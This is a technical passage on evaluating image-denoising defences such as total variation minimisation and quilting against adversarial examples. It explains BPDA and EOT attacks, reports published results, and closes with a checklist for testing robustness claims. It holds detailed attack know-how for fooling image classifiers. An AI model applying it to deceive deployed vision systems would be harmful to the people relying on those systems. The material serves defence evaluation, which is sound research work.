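$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\, \ell(g_r(x), y) = \mathbb{E}_r\, \nabla_x\, \ell(g_r(x), y),$$

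so the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each and takes the mean.

Averaging helps because the random part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the wrong sign 37% of the time, the mean of 10 draws 15% of the time, and the mean of 100 draws less than 0.1% of the time. An attacker can also use a fresh draw at each step, since errors in successive steps partly cancel if the true gradient changes slowly.

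In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) write that EOT requires a differentiable $g$, and they propose non-differentiable operations as a defence against it. EOT does have this requirement on its own, but combining it with BPDA removes the requirement because BPDA supplies a gradient for each draw.

### The combined attack

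Athalye and colleagues combined the two techniques to attack TVM and quilting. The attack, which uses a projection to keep the perturbation within its limit, runs as follows.

1. Start with $x' = x$.
2. Draw $k$ random settings of the transformation. For TVM each setting is a choice of pixel values to keep, and for quilting it is a choice among the nearest patches at every position.
3. Run the real transformation on $x'$ with each setting, which gives $k$ cleaned pictures $z_1, \dots, z_k$.
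4. Compute the gradient $v_j = \nabla_z \ell(z, y)$ at each $z_j$ by ordinary backpropagation through the network, and treat it as the gradient at $x'$.
5. Average the $k$ gradients into $\bar v$.
6. Move $x'$ a short distance along $\bar v$. For a targeted attack, use the target label in place of $y$ and move the opposite way.
7. Project $x'$ back to the permitted distance from $x$, and clip its values to between 0 and 1.
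8. Repeat from step 2 with new draws, then test the result on draws that the attack has not used.

For attacks limited by L2 distance, Athalye and colleagues generally replace step 7 with Carlini and Wagner's approach, which adds the size of the perturbation to the objective as a penalty.

Step 3 is the slow part. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a defence based on JPEG compression, reports about 39 seconds per picture for TVM and 32 seconds for quilting, compared with 0.11 seconds for the undefended network. At that speed, 100 steps with one draw each would take a little over an hour for one picture under TVM, and 100 steps with ten draws each would take nearly 11 hours. This is slow but feasible, and the defender also needs 39 seconds for every picture, attacked or not. Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of security, and do not regard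 one defence as more robust than another because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Why the identity works for total variation minimisation

The usual justification for the stand-in is that $g(x) \approx x$. Qiu and colleagues treat this as the key assumption behind BPDA and design their own defence to violate it. But functions with similar values can have very different derivatives. Rounding to 256 levels, for example, changes a value by at most 0.002, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Conversely, adding 0.3 to every value changes the picture a lot but has the same derivative as the identity. For TVM, a better justification for the stand-in concerns the derivative itself.

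Take TVM without dropout and with the squared data term, so that $g(x)$ is the $z$ that minimises $\frac12\|z - x\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$. Expand the square, drop the term $\frac12\|x\|^2$, which does not depend on $z$, and change the sign. The same $z$ then maximises

$$x \cdot z - \tfrac12\|z\|^2 - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The maximum, written $\varphi(x)$, is convex in $x$ because for any fixed $z$ the expression is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and the maximum over a family of such functions is always convex. The gradient of $\varphi$ at $x$ is the $z$ that attains the maximum, which is $g(x)$, so TVM is the gradient of a convex function. Its Jacobian matrix $J$, whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the change in output value $i$ per unit change in input value $j$, is therefore the matrix of second derivatives of $\varphi$. It is symmetric, and because $\varphi$ is convex it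 is also positive semidefinite, meaning that $u^\top J u \geq 0$ for every $u$.

Now let $v$ be the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$. A small step $\alpha v$ in the input moves the output by about $\alpha J v$, and to first order the loss changes by

$$\alpha\, v^\top J v \;\geq\; 0.$$

To first order, a step along $v$ cannot lower the loss, even though the attacker ignores $J$, the Jacobian of the smoothing. The step leaves the loss unchanged to first order only when $Jv = 0$, meaning that $v$ consists entirely of patterns that the smoothing removes.

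The row of eight pixels from the explanation of TVM makes $J$ visible. With the alternating perturbation, the output has two flat segments of four pixels. The level of each is the average of its four inputs plus or minus a constant, so $J$ consists of two blocks like this one, with zeros elsewhere:

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

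Multiplying by $J$ replaces each entry of $v$ with the average over its segment. Suppose $v = (3, 1, 1, -1, 2, 0, -2, 0)$. The averages are 1 over the left four entries and 0 over the right four, so $v^\top J v = 4 \times 1^2 + 4 \times 0^2 = 4$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the loss rises by 0.004. Replacing $J$ with the identity gives a predicted rise of 0.020, which has the right sign but is five times too large.

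A steadily rising row has no flat segments in its interior, so each output value there changes one for one with its own input, and $J$ is exactly the identity. The stand-in is therefore most accurate on slopes and blurred edges, where TVM also removes the smallest part of a perturbation.

The derivative is undefined only where a segment is about to merge or split. In a row of two pixels with $\lambda = 0.04$, each output changes only with its own input if the inputs differ by more than 0.08, and both outputs equal the average if they differ by less. At a difference of exactly 0.08, the two rules meet and $J$ is undefined. Such inputs are so rare that an attack will almost never land on one. In this form TVM is differentiable nearly everywhere, so "difficult to differentiate through", the phrase in Guo and colleagues' discussion, fits it better than "non-differentiable", the word in their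 abstract.

The argument guarantees progress, though it may be slow. In the row of eight pixels, a step of the same length along the true gradient $Jv$ would have raised the loss by about 0.009, more than twice as much as the identity step did. The rest of the identity step goes into patterns that TVM deletes, which still count towards the size of the perturbation. For a linear classifier, BPDA with the identity would not improve on the gray-box attack, because the gradient of a linear function is the same at $x'$ and at $g(x')$. BPDA has an advantage on a real network because the network's gradient changes from one picture to another. An attacker who needed faster progress could choose a better stand-in than the identity, such as one that averages the gradient over the flat areas of the cleaned picture.

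### Where the exact argument fails

Dropout breaks the symmetry of $J$. A dropped value has no influence on the output, yet the output at its position still depends on the values around it. Take two neighbouring pixels and suppose that the draw keeps only the first. TVM fills in the second with the same value, so both outputs follow the first input:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

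If $v = (1, -3)$, a step of $\alpha v$ raises the first input, and therefore both outputs, by $\alpha$. The loss changes by $\alpha(1 - 3) = -2\alpha$, so the step weakens the attack. If the draw keeps only the second pixel, the same step lowers both outputs by $3\alpha$ and raises the loss by $6\alpha$.

Averaged over these two equally likely draws, the loss rises by $2\alpha$. It rises because the average of the two Jacobians is the ordinary averaging matrix, with $\frac12$ in every entry, which is symmetric and positive semidefinite. The same holds for a longer flat segment if its edges stay in place from draw to draw. EOT therefore reduces noise here and also restores the property that justifies using the identity in place of the Jacobian. In a real picture it restores this property only approximately, because the segment edges shift between draws and change the network's gradient.

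A separate problem is that FGSM and the usual L-infinity version of PGD use only the signs of $v$, so their steps can lower the loss. For example, if $v = (3, -1, -1, -0.5)$ on a flat segment of four pixels, the average is positive, so raising the whole segment would raise the loss. But three of the four signs are negative, so a sign step lowers the segment's average and therefore the loss. Projecting the perturbation back to its permitted size can also turn a step that raises the loss into one that lowers it. Finally, the guarantee depends on the squared data term, which the released code uses. The formula printed by Guo and colleagues uses the unsquared length instead, so the strength of the smoothing depends on the picture, and $J$ need not be symmetric.

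Because of this, individual steps can go wrong, but the attack can still work. Whether it succeeds over many steps has to be tested by experiment.

### Quilting has no slope to follow

The output of quilting stays the same until the input changes enough to switch a patch, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere and is no help to the attacker. The identity is not a useful approximation of that derivative, and has to be judged as a substitute by what happens when a patch switches.

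Suppose that the nearest database patch to $q$ is $a$ and the nearest patch to the altered $q'$ is $b$. Then $q$ is at least as close to $a$ as to $b$, and $q'$ at least as close to $b$ as to $a$. Adding the two statements, written as squared distances, leaves

$$(q' - q)\cdot(b - a) \;\geq\; 0.$$

When an attacker changes an input patch, the output patch never moves against the direction of that change. If the change follows the classifier's gradient $v$ and the output switches from patch $a$ to patch $b$, then $v \cdot (b - a) \geq 0$, so to first order the new patch is no better for the defender than the old one. The same inequality holds for the average of the ten nearest patches, so choosing among them at random does not change the result on average.

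This makes the identity better than a blind guess, but still only a rough guide. The gradient describes small changes, but the jump from $a$ to $b$ in the earlier example had a length of 0.40. Overlaps weaken the argument further, because each patch is chosen for its match over 25 pixels, but some of those pixels in the output come from neighbouring patches.

Until the choice of patch changes, deterministic quilting returns the same mosaic and therefore the same gradient, so successive attack steps add up in one direction. In the example, the choice changes after a shift of 0.0255. With steps of 0.002 straight towards $b$, the first twelve would have no visible effect and the thirteenth would switch the patch, so an attacker who stopped after ten would conclude that the defence had worked.

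### Complete success at the smallest perturbation size

Athalye and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures with InceptionV3, a convolutional network that labels 78% of clean pictures correctly. They drew a random target label for each picture and counted the attack as successful only if the system returned that label. They chose targeted attacks because confusing two closely related classes, such as German shepherd and Doberman, means little.

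They first confirmed the original claim. At a normalised dissimilarity of 0.01, the strongest of the five transformations gave more than 60% accuracy on InceptionV3 against attacks that ignored the transformations, as it had on Guo and colleagues' ResNet-50. Then they attacked through the transformations, using EOT for cropping, BPDA for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and both for TVM and quilting. They report that, at the same dissimilarity, these attacks had a targeted success rate of 100% and reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest defence. With no failures in 1,000 pictures, the true failure rate is very likely below 0.3%.

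The paper's table gives a small root-mean-square perturbation of 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. The text says 0.05, which appears to be a misprint. Guo, Frank and Weinberger needed about 0.0053 to attack an undefended ResNet-50 in 2018. The comparison is loose because the networks and goals differ, but it gives no sign that TVM or quilting forces an informed attacker to use a larger perturbation. Qiu and colleagues seem to have repeated the misprint, since they cite the paper for an L2 limit of 0.05, which is ten times the table's figure if they use the same unit.

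Athalye and colleagues describe a standard InceptionV3, so they apparently did not attack the networks that performed best for Guo and colleagues, which were trained on smoothed or quilted pictures. However, nothing in the attack depends on how the network was trained, and retraining makes a network more accurate on the transformed pictures without making it harder to differentiate. The paper gives no separate figures for TVM and quilting. It also doesn't give, for either defence, the stricter count it reports for two other random defences, in which an attack succeeds only if all ten draws give a wrong label.

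Athalye and colleagues broke each transformation separately and did not attack the combinations. They acknowledge this in the slides for a conference talk on the paper, but argue that an ensemble of weak defences is usually not strong unless there is reason to think its members cover each other's weaknesses. TVM and quilting do seem to fail in different parts of a picture, which might be such a reason. However, an attacker can use the same method against both, by including TVM reconstructions and quilted mosaics among the $k$ draws and averaging over all of them. It is an open question whether one perturbation of size 0.01 would defeat the ensemble as completely, but the ease of the separate attacks makes it likely.

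### A second test with the same code

The number of steps the attack needs is less certain. Athalye and colleagues report using between 100 and 10,000 steps across all their attacks, as many as it took to converge. They found that ten draws per step were enough against another random defence, which switches off parts of the network, but they give no figures for TVM or quilting.

Liu and colleagues ran the released BPDA code for 100 steps on Inception v3, using pictures the network had classified correctly, and compared several transformations with their own method.

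| Transformation | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| Quilting | 72% | 0% |
| TVM | 68% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 50.5% for quilting and 59.8% for TVM against six attacks that ignored the transformation, using a smaller network, MobileNet. Both fell to zero when the attack was computed through the transformation. So 100 steps are enough to defeat either defence, at least under their conditions. The test used only 100 attacked pictures, so the true accuracy could be as high as about 3%, and their description gives no perturbation limit. The test also shares its code with the original study, so an error in that code would affect both. Neither paper shows how the accuracy of TVM or quilting falls from step to step,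 so it is unclear whether ten steps would have been enough.

Harsh JPEG compression did better than either TVM or quilting. Liu and colleagues' own defence, a redesigned form of JPEG, did better still and kept 60% at its strongest setting. They attribute the JPEG results to coarse rounding, which can absorb a larger perturbation. But coarse rounding also makes the identity a worse stand-in, since many small steps then have no effect on the output, so the attack may have been too weak. This crude attack was enough to show that TVM and quilting can be broken, but a better stand-in or more steps might still break the JPEG defences.

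### Keeping the quilting process secret

In a footnote, Athalye and colleagues report a reply from Guo and colleagues, who suggested that their defence might be stronger against an attacker without complete information about the exact quilting process. The footnote gives no experiment or figure to support this suggestion, which concerns a weaker attacker and does not challenge the result.

The strength of the defence depends largely on which part stays secret. The algorithm can't be secret, since anyone can run it with the defenders' public code package, *adversarial image defenses*. Qiu and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and test only against attackers who know the defence. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues insist that a threat model must assume the attacker has read the paper.

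The patch database is a better candidate. A defender could sample a million patches, keep them private and replace them from time to time, like a cryptographic key. An attacker without the database cannot compute which patches will switch. A different database might contain neither $a$ nor $b$ from the earlier example, so perturbations that depend on many such exact switches would probably lose much of their effect.

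But keeping the database secret is weak protection in other respects. If the attacker knows that the patches come from ImageNet, the database is one more random draw from a known distribution, so the attacker can build several similar databases and average over them with EOT. The white-box attacker in the 2018 test handled the defence's hidden random choices in the same way, and accuracy was still 0%. An attacker who shifts brightness needs no details of the database, because the shifts survive quilting with any database that has enough flat patches. The database also stays the same from one picture to the next, unlike the choice among ten neighbours, so an attacker who can submit pictures and read the labels has time to learn how the system responds.

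Secrecy could therefore increase the perturbation size an attacker needs. This would be simple to test by computing the attack with one database and measuring accuracy with another. The reply is weaker for TVM, because the defender could hide only the dropout probability and the smoothing weight, and an attacker could average over a range of plausible values for both.

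## How to test a denoising defence

Guo et al. and Athalye et al. reached opposite verdicts on total variation minimisation (TVM) and quilting because they used different attacks. The inventor of a defence is usually the one who attacks it, and has an incentive to stop when the attack fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises inventors to then try as hard as they can to break their own defence.

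### Stating the claim

The test starts with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, the latter because an attacker with no limits can repaint the whole picture. A complete claim for TVM might be that 60% of ImageNet test pictures keep their correct label under untargeted attacks with a normalised L2 dissimilarity of up to 0.06, when the attacker has the network, the solver, the dropout probability and $\lambda$, but not the random draws.

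Anyone claiming that quilting is robust must also specify whether the attacker has the patch database. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Nobody has shown that a private database meets the second condition, so the attacker should have the database in the main test.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, so by their standard the original study's gray-box setting cannot supply the main result. An attack must also stay within the defence's stated threat model. If the defence claims robustness to L2 perturbations up to a certain size, a larger perturbation does not refute the claim.

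### Checking the attack on the undefended network

Before attacking $h(g(x))$, the tester should run the same attack on $h$ alone, at the same perturbation limit. An ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy should fall to about 0%. If it doesn't, the attack software is faulty or badly configured, and its failure against the defence wouldn't be evidence that the defence works.

Faulty attack software is common. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came, across perturbation sizes, to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, one well-known attack scored 90.9% with one library's code and 26% with another's. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. They also recommend saving the best perturbation an attack finds, because many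 libraries return the last one, which may be worse.

### More than one stand-in for the derivative

To attack through $g$, the tester needs to try more than one substitute for its derivative. The identity takes the least computation. For TVM, the tester can also unroll the solver, using automatic differentiation to work back through every update. This is possible because the updates are averages and shrinkages, which have derivatives almost everywhere. At the released settings, a full run makes 1,000 passes over the image. Storing all 150,528 values after each pass takes about 0.6 gigabytes, so memory is not an obstacle.

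The unrolled gradient could still shrink to nothing as it goes back through so many passes. The tester can check any stand-in by freezing the dropout draw, moving the picture a small distance along the gradient, and comparing the actual and predicted changes in the loss. In the earlier example with a row of eight pixels, the change predicted using the identity was five times too large.

Quilting has no solver to unroll, but a tester can soften its choice of patch. In the backward pass only, a weighted average of the candidate patches replaces the nearest one, with weights proportional to

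$$\exp\left(-\|q - p\|^2 / \tau\right).$$

In the earlier example, the input patch $q$ is 0.50 from patch $a$ and 0.52 from patch $b$. At $\tau = 0.02$, patch $b$ gets about a quarter of the weight, and the attacker can use the gradient to increase it. At $\tau = 0.002$, $b$ gets 0.004% and the gradient almost vanishes. A tester who tried only the smaller value would wrongly conclude that quilting cannot be differentiated usefully.

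A third kind of stand-in is a neural network trained to imitate $g$. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) compared the options in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, and this one did worst. They attacked a defence that applies a random series of image transformations, which they restricted to differentiable ones so that they could also use the exact gradient.

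| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Imitation network for most transformations | 65% |
| Identity | 41% |
| Exact gradient | 26% |

The inventors of that defence had tested it with networks trained to imitate it. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor result, including two that could also affect tests of TVM. Each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, whereas under TVM a flat area of sky changes as one piece, however wide it is. The networks had also trained on untransformed pictures but received partly transformed ones during the attack. A network imitating TVM would need a wide field of view and some attacked pictures in its training set.

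Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, trained an imitator to attack their own defence, which adds strong noise to a picture before classification. The attack lowered accuracy by less than one point. This is little evidence that the defence is good, because the imitator was poor and fitted its training pictures but not new ones.

### Steps, random draws and cost

An attack with too few steps, or steps that are too small, can hide a defence's complete failure. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined a defence that combines several diverse networks. The original test on CIFAR-10 used 10 steps, each a tenth of the maximum permitted change, so an attack that took one step in the wrong direction could no longer reach that maximum. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages.

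| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| Another attack on the surviving pictures | 0% |

Step size matters even more for quilting, whose output does not respond at all until a patch switches.

Attacks on randomised defences also need to average the gradient over enough random draws at each step. Of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, ME-Net is the most similar to TVM. It drops pixels at random and fills them in by matrix estimation. Its inventors attacked it by treating this preprocessing as the identity when computing gradients, with several restarts but only one draw per step. When reproduced, this attack left 35% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 40 draws, and accuracy fell to 15%. The restarts had not helped much because each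 one followed an equally noisy gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues then removed the cleaning step and attacked the bare network, which had trained on reconstructed pictures. They could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of ME-Net's remaining robustness therefore seems to have come from the training, not the cleaning. A test of TVM or quilting with a retrained network needs the same control.

The number of draws needed varies by defence. Athalye and colleagues found 10 sufficient in one case. In *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on a defence that repeatedly adds noise and denoises, the attack stopped improving at 20 to 30. In the earlier example, where the noisy gradient has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, averaging 30 draws cuts the share of wrong signs from 37% to 3%. The practical rule is to double the steps and the draws until accuracy stops falling, and to publish the curve. An attack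 that reuses the same 30 dropout masks at every step can overfit to them and fail on new ones.

However, accuracy can stay flat as the number of draws increases either because there are already enough draws or because the stand-in gradient points in the wrong direction. Averaging over more draws removes noise but not systematic error. Xiao and Zheng used 500 draws, showed that accuracy did not depend on the number, and concluded that 500 was enough for a thorough test. But accuracy was flat from the start, so a wrong stand-in could also explain their result.

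The cost is considerable. An attack with 1,000 steps and 30 draws per step needs

$$1{,}000 \times 30 = 30{,}000$$

transformations per picture. At the 39 seconds that Liu and colleagues reported for TVM, one picture would take 13.5 days. A thousand pictures would keep one machine busy for 37 years.

A tester can avoid most of this computation by starting with an attack that takes little of it. Suppose an attack of 100 steps with one draw each succeeds on 950 of the 1,000 pictures. Running the full attack only on the other 50 cuts the total from 30 million transformations to 1.6 million. A faster solver would also help, and the tester is responsible for writing one.

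### Attacks that do not need the gradient of the defence

The tester should use transfer attacks and query attacks to check the gradient attack. For TVM and quilting, the tester should compute perturbations on $h$ alone, on a different network, and on a separate network trained on transformed images. The tester should also include low-frequency perturbations, because smooth changes pass through both methods.

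Random defences can interfere with query attacks because the same picture can produce different outputs. Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave little weight to ME-Net's success against two such attacks. The tester can average several outputs per query, though this requires running the model more times.

Quilting's discrete jumps call for a similar approach. Against a network with discontinuous internal switches, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps, estimating a smoothed gradient at each one from 20,000 small random changes to the picture. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. The same method would need two million quilting transformations per picture, which would take about two years at the published speed of 32 seconds each. Because that is impractical, a paper that reports that quilting withstood query attacks should state how many queries the attacks used.

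### Scoring pictures and counting them

Robust accuracy against several attacks is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every one of them. Suppose three attacks leave 40, 35 and 50 of 100 pictures correctly classified, but only 12 pictures are correct under all three. The robust accuracy is 12%, although the lowest result for a single attack is 35%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting picture by picture in this way. Xiao and Zheng's "worst-case" figure of 78.1% appears to be the lowest result for a single attack, so counting by picture could give a lower figure.

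Counting a picture as a failure if any attack on it succeeds can also make a random defence look weaker than it is. If a picture gets a wrong label in 5% of draws without any attack, then ten useless attacks, each judged on one draw, will produce at least one wrong label 40% of the time. Testers can avoid this by choosing the most effective attack for each picture on one set of draws and scoring it on another.

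The scoring rule itself can change the result beyond recognition. Suppose every attacked picture gets a wrong label in 70% of independent draws. The chance that at least one of ten draws is right is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

| A picture counts as correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| one draw is right | 30% |
| at least one of ten draws is right | 97% |
| most of eleven draws are right | 8% |
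| all ten draws are right | 0.0006% |

All four figures describe the same defence under the same attack. Athalye and colleagues sometimes used the rule in the second row, which is generous to the defence, to show that an attack succeeded even under that rule. A defender who used it to claim 97% would mislead readers. The rule in the last row applies when an attacker can submit a picture ten times and needs only one success. The test's rule should match how the system will make decisions. If the system averages predictions over several draws, as Guo and colleagues do for some combinations, the test and the attack should average too.

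Reporting two rules side by side is useful because a large gap between the rows means that the attack is unreliable from draw to draw, and perhaps that more draws per step would strengthen it. If 70% of the pictures failed on every draw and the other 30% never did, all four rows would show 30%.

Slow transformations tempt testers to use few pictures. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin is about

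$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A measured accuracy of 60% on 189 pictures has a margin of error of 7 points, so the true accuracy under that attack could be from 53% to 67%. With 1,000 pictures the margin is 3 points. Repeating the test on the same 189 pictures with new random draws doesn't reduce the error from the choice of pictures. The margin also doesn't account for a weak attack, which raises the measured accuracy however many pictures are tested.

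*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, guidance from Carlini's website, warns against subtracting robust accuracies measured on different datasets and calls this the most common comparison in the literature.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect that the gradient is unreliable. They add that the list may not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of these results may still not be robust.

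One-step attacks should not beat iterated ones. In a white-box test of TVM, for example, FGSM that treats the defence as the identity when computing gradients might reduce accuracy to 30%, while 100 steps of PGD reduce it only to 45%. More steps can only help a working attack, so PGD must have got stuck or followed noisy gradients. The low FGSM result in Guo and colleagues' gray-box table shows the same pattern, though the attacker there did not differentiate through the defence.

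An attacker who knows less about a defence should not do better than one who knows more. A test of quilting is therefore suspect if perturbations from an unrelated network fool the system more often than perturbations computed through the quilting step. This happened in Xiao and Zheng's test, where a transfer attack left 78.1% accuracy and their best attack through the defence left 80.2%. They treat the difference as slight, but a white-box attacker could have used the transferred images, so their white-box attack was not as strong as it could be. Tramèr and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack only matches one that ignores the defence.

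An attack without limits should always succeed, and this is easy to check for both methods. With an L-infinity limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey. TVM leaves it grey, and quilting returns much the same mosaic for every picture, so accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes must fall to roughly 0.1%. If the measured accuracy is still 20%, the attack is weaker than turning every picture grey, which needs no gradient. Tramèr and colleagues spotted one broken defence from its reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this limit.

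Random sampling is a weak attack, so it should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have only a 0.1% probability of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion. Athalye and colleagues suggest testing 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation limit. TVM removes most random noise, so a successful random attack on it would be especially suspicious. Quilting is more sensitive, because noise changes which patches it selects in some places, and this might change the label of a picture near the boundary between two labels. For both defences, the tester has to repeat any apparent success with new random draws, because a defence that errs once in 1,000 draws will err about 100 times in 100,000 trials, whatever the perturbation.

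Finally, an attack should succeed more often when the perturbation limit is larger. In a white-box test, a TVM or quilting accuracy curve that stays level from a dissimilarity of 0.01 to 0.08 would be a reason to distrust the attack. Quilting's accuracy did stay nearly level in the first experiment by Guo and colleagues, which was not a white-box test, and this looked like strength at the time.

### The limits of a standard suite

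Running a ready-made collection of attacks would save much of this work, and the usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It combines two forms of PGD that need no tuning, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a query attack. Its settings are fixed, so a defender can't choose weak ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack on 1,024 pictures and cites the 2019 advice from Carlini and colleagues as the reason.

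AutoAttack's fixed settings also prevent it from adapting to the defence, so it can greatly overstate robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a random defence that had 89% accuracy on clean pictures. Its accuracy was 85% under AutoAttack with averaging over random draws, 71% under an ordinary PGD attack with averaging, and 6% under an attack they designed for the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues reach the same view from a wider sample of thirteen defences from leading conferences. Their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without accounting for how the new defence differed. The successful attacks used existing tools, but no single attack would have worked on every defence. AutoAttack had also been run on four of the defences, and on two of them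 it only partly succeeded, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it.

BPDA with the identity as the backward pass, with gradients averaged over the defence's random draws, is now a standard attack on denoising defences such as TVM and quilting. A new denoiser could resist it by shifting the picture sideways, so that the gradient arrives at the wrong pixels. The tester would then have to notice the shift and undo it in the backward pass.

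### A checklist for reading a claim

Published summaries do not always do this checking. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, repeat the original claim that a method called defensive distillation cut attack success from 95% to under 0.5%. They attribute the gain to gradients that shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$, which is a textbook case of a vanishing gradient, and Carlini and Wagner had reported in 2016 that the method was not robust. Self-assessment has its limits too. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), in an appendix that answers the 2019 checklist item by item, meets the request for a precise threat model partly by asserting that the defence does not obfuscate gradients. For a claim about TVM, quilting or a similar denoiser, these questions need answers with numbers in them:

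1. Does the attacker have the weights, the transformation and its settings, including any patch database?
2. What is the perturbation limit, and in which unit?
3. Does the same attack reduce the undefended network to about 0%?
4. Which stand-ins did the attack use for the derivative of $g$, and did anyone compare them?
5. How many steps and draws did it use, how large were the steps, and where did accuracy stop falling?
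6. Did it beat one-step, transfer, query and random attacks?
7. Does accuracy drop to chance when the limit allows a uniform grey picture?
8. Does the result count the worst attack on each picture, and what makes a random defence "correct"?
9. How many pictures were in the test, and what is the margin?
10. How robust is the retrained network without the transformation?

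## Adding randomness, adversarial training or learned denoisers

After the 2018 attacks, some researchers kept a cleaning step in front of the classifier but made it less predictable. Others paired the cleaning step with a more robust classifier, or replaced the step's fixed formula with a model trained on photographs. Few of these systems use total variation minimisation (TVM) or quilting, so most of the evidence concerns related methods.

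### A barrage of random transformations

Edward Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, in 2019. For each picture, it draws several transformations from a long list and applies them in random order with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of several defences, the transformations fall into ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising.

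With 26 transformations on the list and five applied to each picture, there are

$$26 \times 25 \times 24 \times 23 \times 22 = 7{,}893{,}600$$

possible sequences, before counting the random settings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reasons that so many possibilities make it very hard for an attacker to prepare. But an attacker who averages gradients over random draws (EOT) does not have to prepare for each sequence. The error of the average depends on the number of draws and on how much their gradients disagree. The number of possible sequences matters no more than the size of a country matters to the accuracy of an opinion poll.

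Raff's group reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the adversarially trained network must have scored below 4.2%, and the ratio is high in large part because this baseline was weak. The group's attacks did account for the defence, using EOT and small networks that imitated the transformations in the backward pass.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, since the original code and weights were not public, and compared several gradients. They used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and 40 attack steps. The nearly complete BaRT gave the same ranking of gradients as the version restricted to differentiable transformations:

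| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52% |
| Identity | 36% |
| Exact where possible, imitation networks elsewhere | 25% |

The kind of attack that Raff's group had used left the model with twice the accuracy that the strongest attack in the table did. Even 25% is probably too high an estimate of accuracy under attack, because Sitawarin and colleagues later developed a much stronger attack but tested it only on a defence of their own.

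That defence draws on 33 transformations, all differentiable or replaced by smooth versions, with settings tuned automatically for robustness. It kept 71% accuracy under a standard EOT attack but only 6% under their new one. The new attack differs from the standard one in three ways, of which the change of loss function is the easiest to follow.

The standard attack averages the cross-entropy loss over the random draws. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct label's score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of that label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 in one draw and 0.10 in another, the sizes are 0.01 and 0.90. The second draw then counts 90 times as much, although the network already gets it wrong. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the network's raw scores over the draws, which gives every draw the same weight, and maximise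 the lead of the best wrong label over the correct one.

They also treated each random draw as a slightly different network, and borrowed a technique from transfer attacks that gives more weight to gradients passing through a network's skip connections. Finally, they replaced plain gradient steps with several running averages of past gradients, each giving older gradients a different weight. Using only the running averages reduced accuracy to 23%, and using only the other two changes reduced it to 51%.

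All of this reduces noise. For a smooth convex problem, the error after $T$ noisy steps shrinks like

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient. A network's loss is not convex, but the formula explains why a better loss function helps so much. Once the second term dominates, halving $\sigma$ saves three quarters of the steps, and a change of loss function costs almost nothing.

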